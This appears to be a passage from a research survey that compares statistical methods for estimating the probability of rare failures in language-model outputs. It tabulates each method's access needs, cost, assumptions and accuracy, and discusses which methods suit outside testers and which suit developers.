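| Plain sampling | Outputs | about 100/p outputs for a 10% error | Independent outputs | 1/√(number of failures) |
| Steered model with weights | Model weights | 500–1,000 outputs per query | The altered model covers the original's failures | Mostly agreed with plain sampling; 31–129% in an outside test |
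| Trained altered model | Model weights and a guiding score | 128 outputs per estimate, plus training | The guide covers all ways of failing | Within a factor of about 16 in 95% of estimates below one in ten million |
| Copying promising outputs | Internal activations | 1,024–14,336 outputs per query | Early signs of failure are informative | 14–26% at probabilities of 0.25–4% |
| Markov chains | Control over where the model continues a text, and a graded score | about 400 million word fragments for one query | The chains visit every kind of failure | Probably the right order of magnitude |
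| Learned mix of queries | Outputs and known query frequencies | up to 156 times fewer runs than plain sampling | Failures cluster on a few values | Relative standard errors mostly around 1% |
| Subset simulation | Outputs and a graded severity | 200–3,700 runs | Mild cases lead to severe ones | Agreed with plain sampling in four cases |
| Extrapolation from logits | Logits | Not comparable (very small models) | The tail has the fitted shape | Usually larger than for importance sampling |
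| Path of altered models | Logits of both models | up to 100 outputs per point on the path | The logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line | Known only for ranking queries |

The errors in the last column come from different models, behaviours and probabilities, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The access column matters more to outside testers, because those who can only send queries and read outputs have to choose among plain sampling, a learned mix of queries and subset simulation. The other methods are for developers, testers with special access and anyone studying a model whose weights are public.

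For estimating the overall failure rate on a fixed budget, sampling one ordinary output for each of many fresh queries is often still better, because even exact failure probabilities for 1,000 queries leave out any risky queries that the sample missed. Importance sampling within queries is worthwhile when the individual probabilities matter, for example as inputs to a forecast of the worst query.
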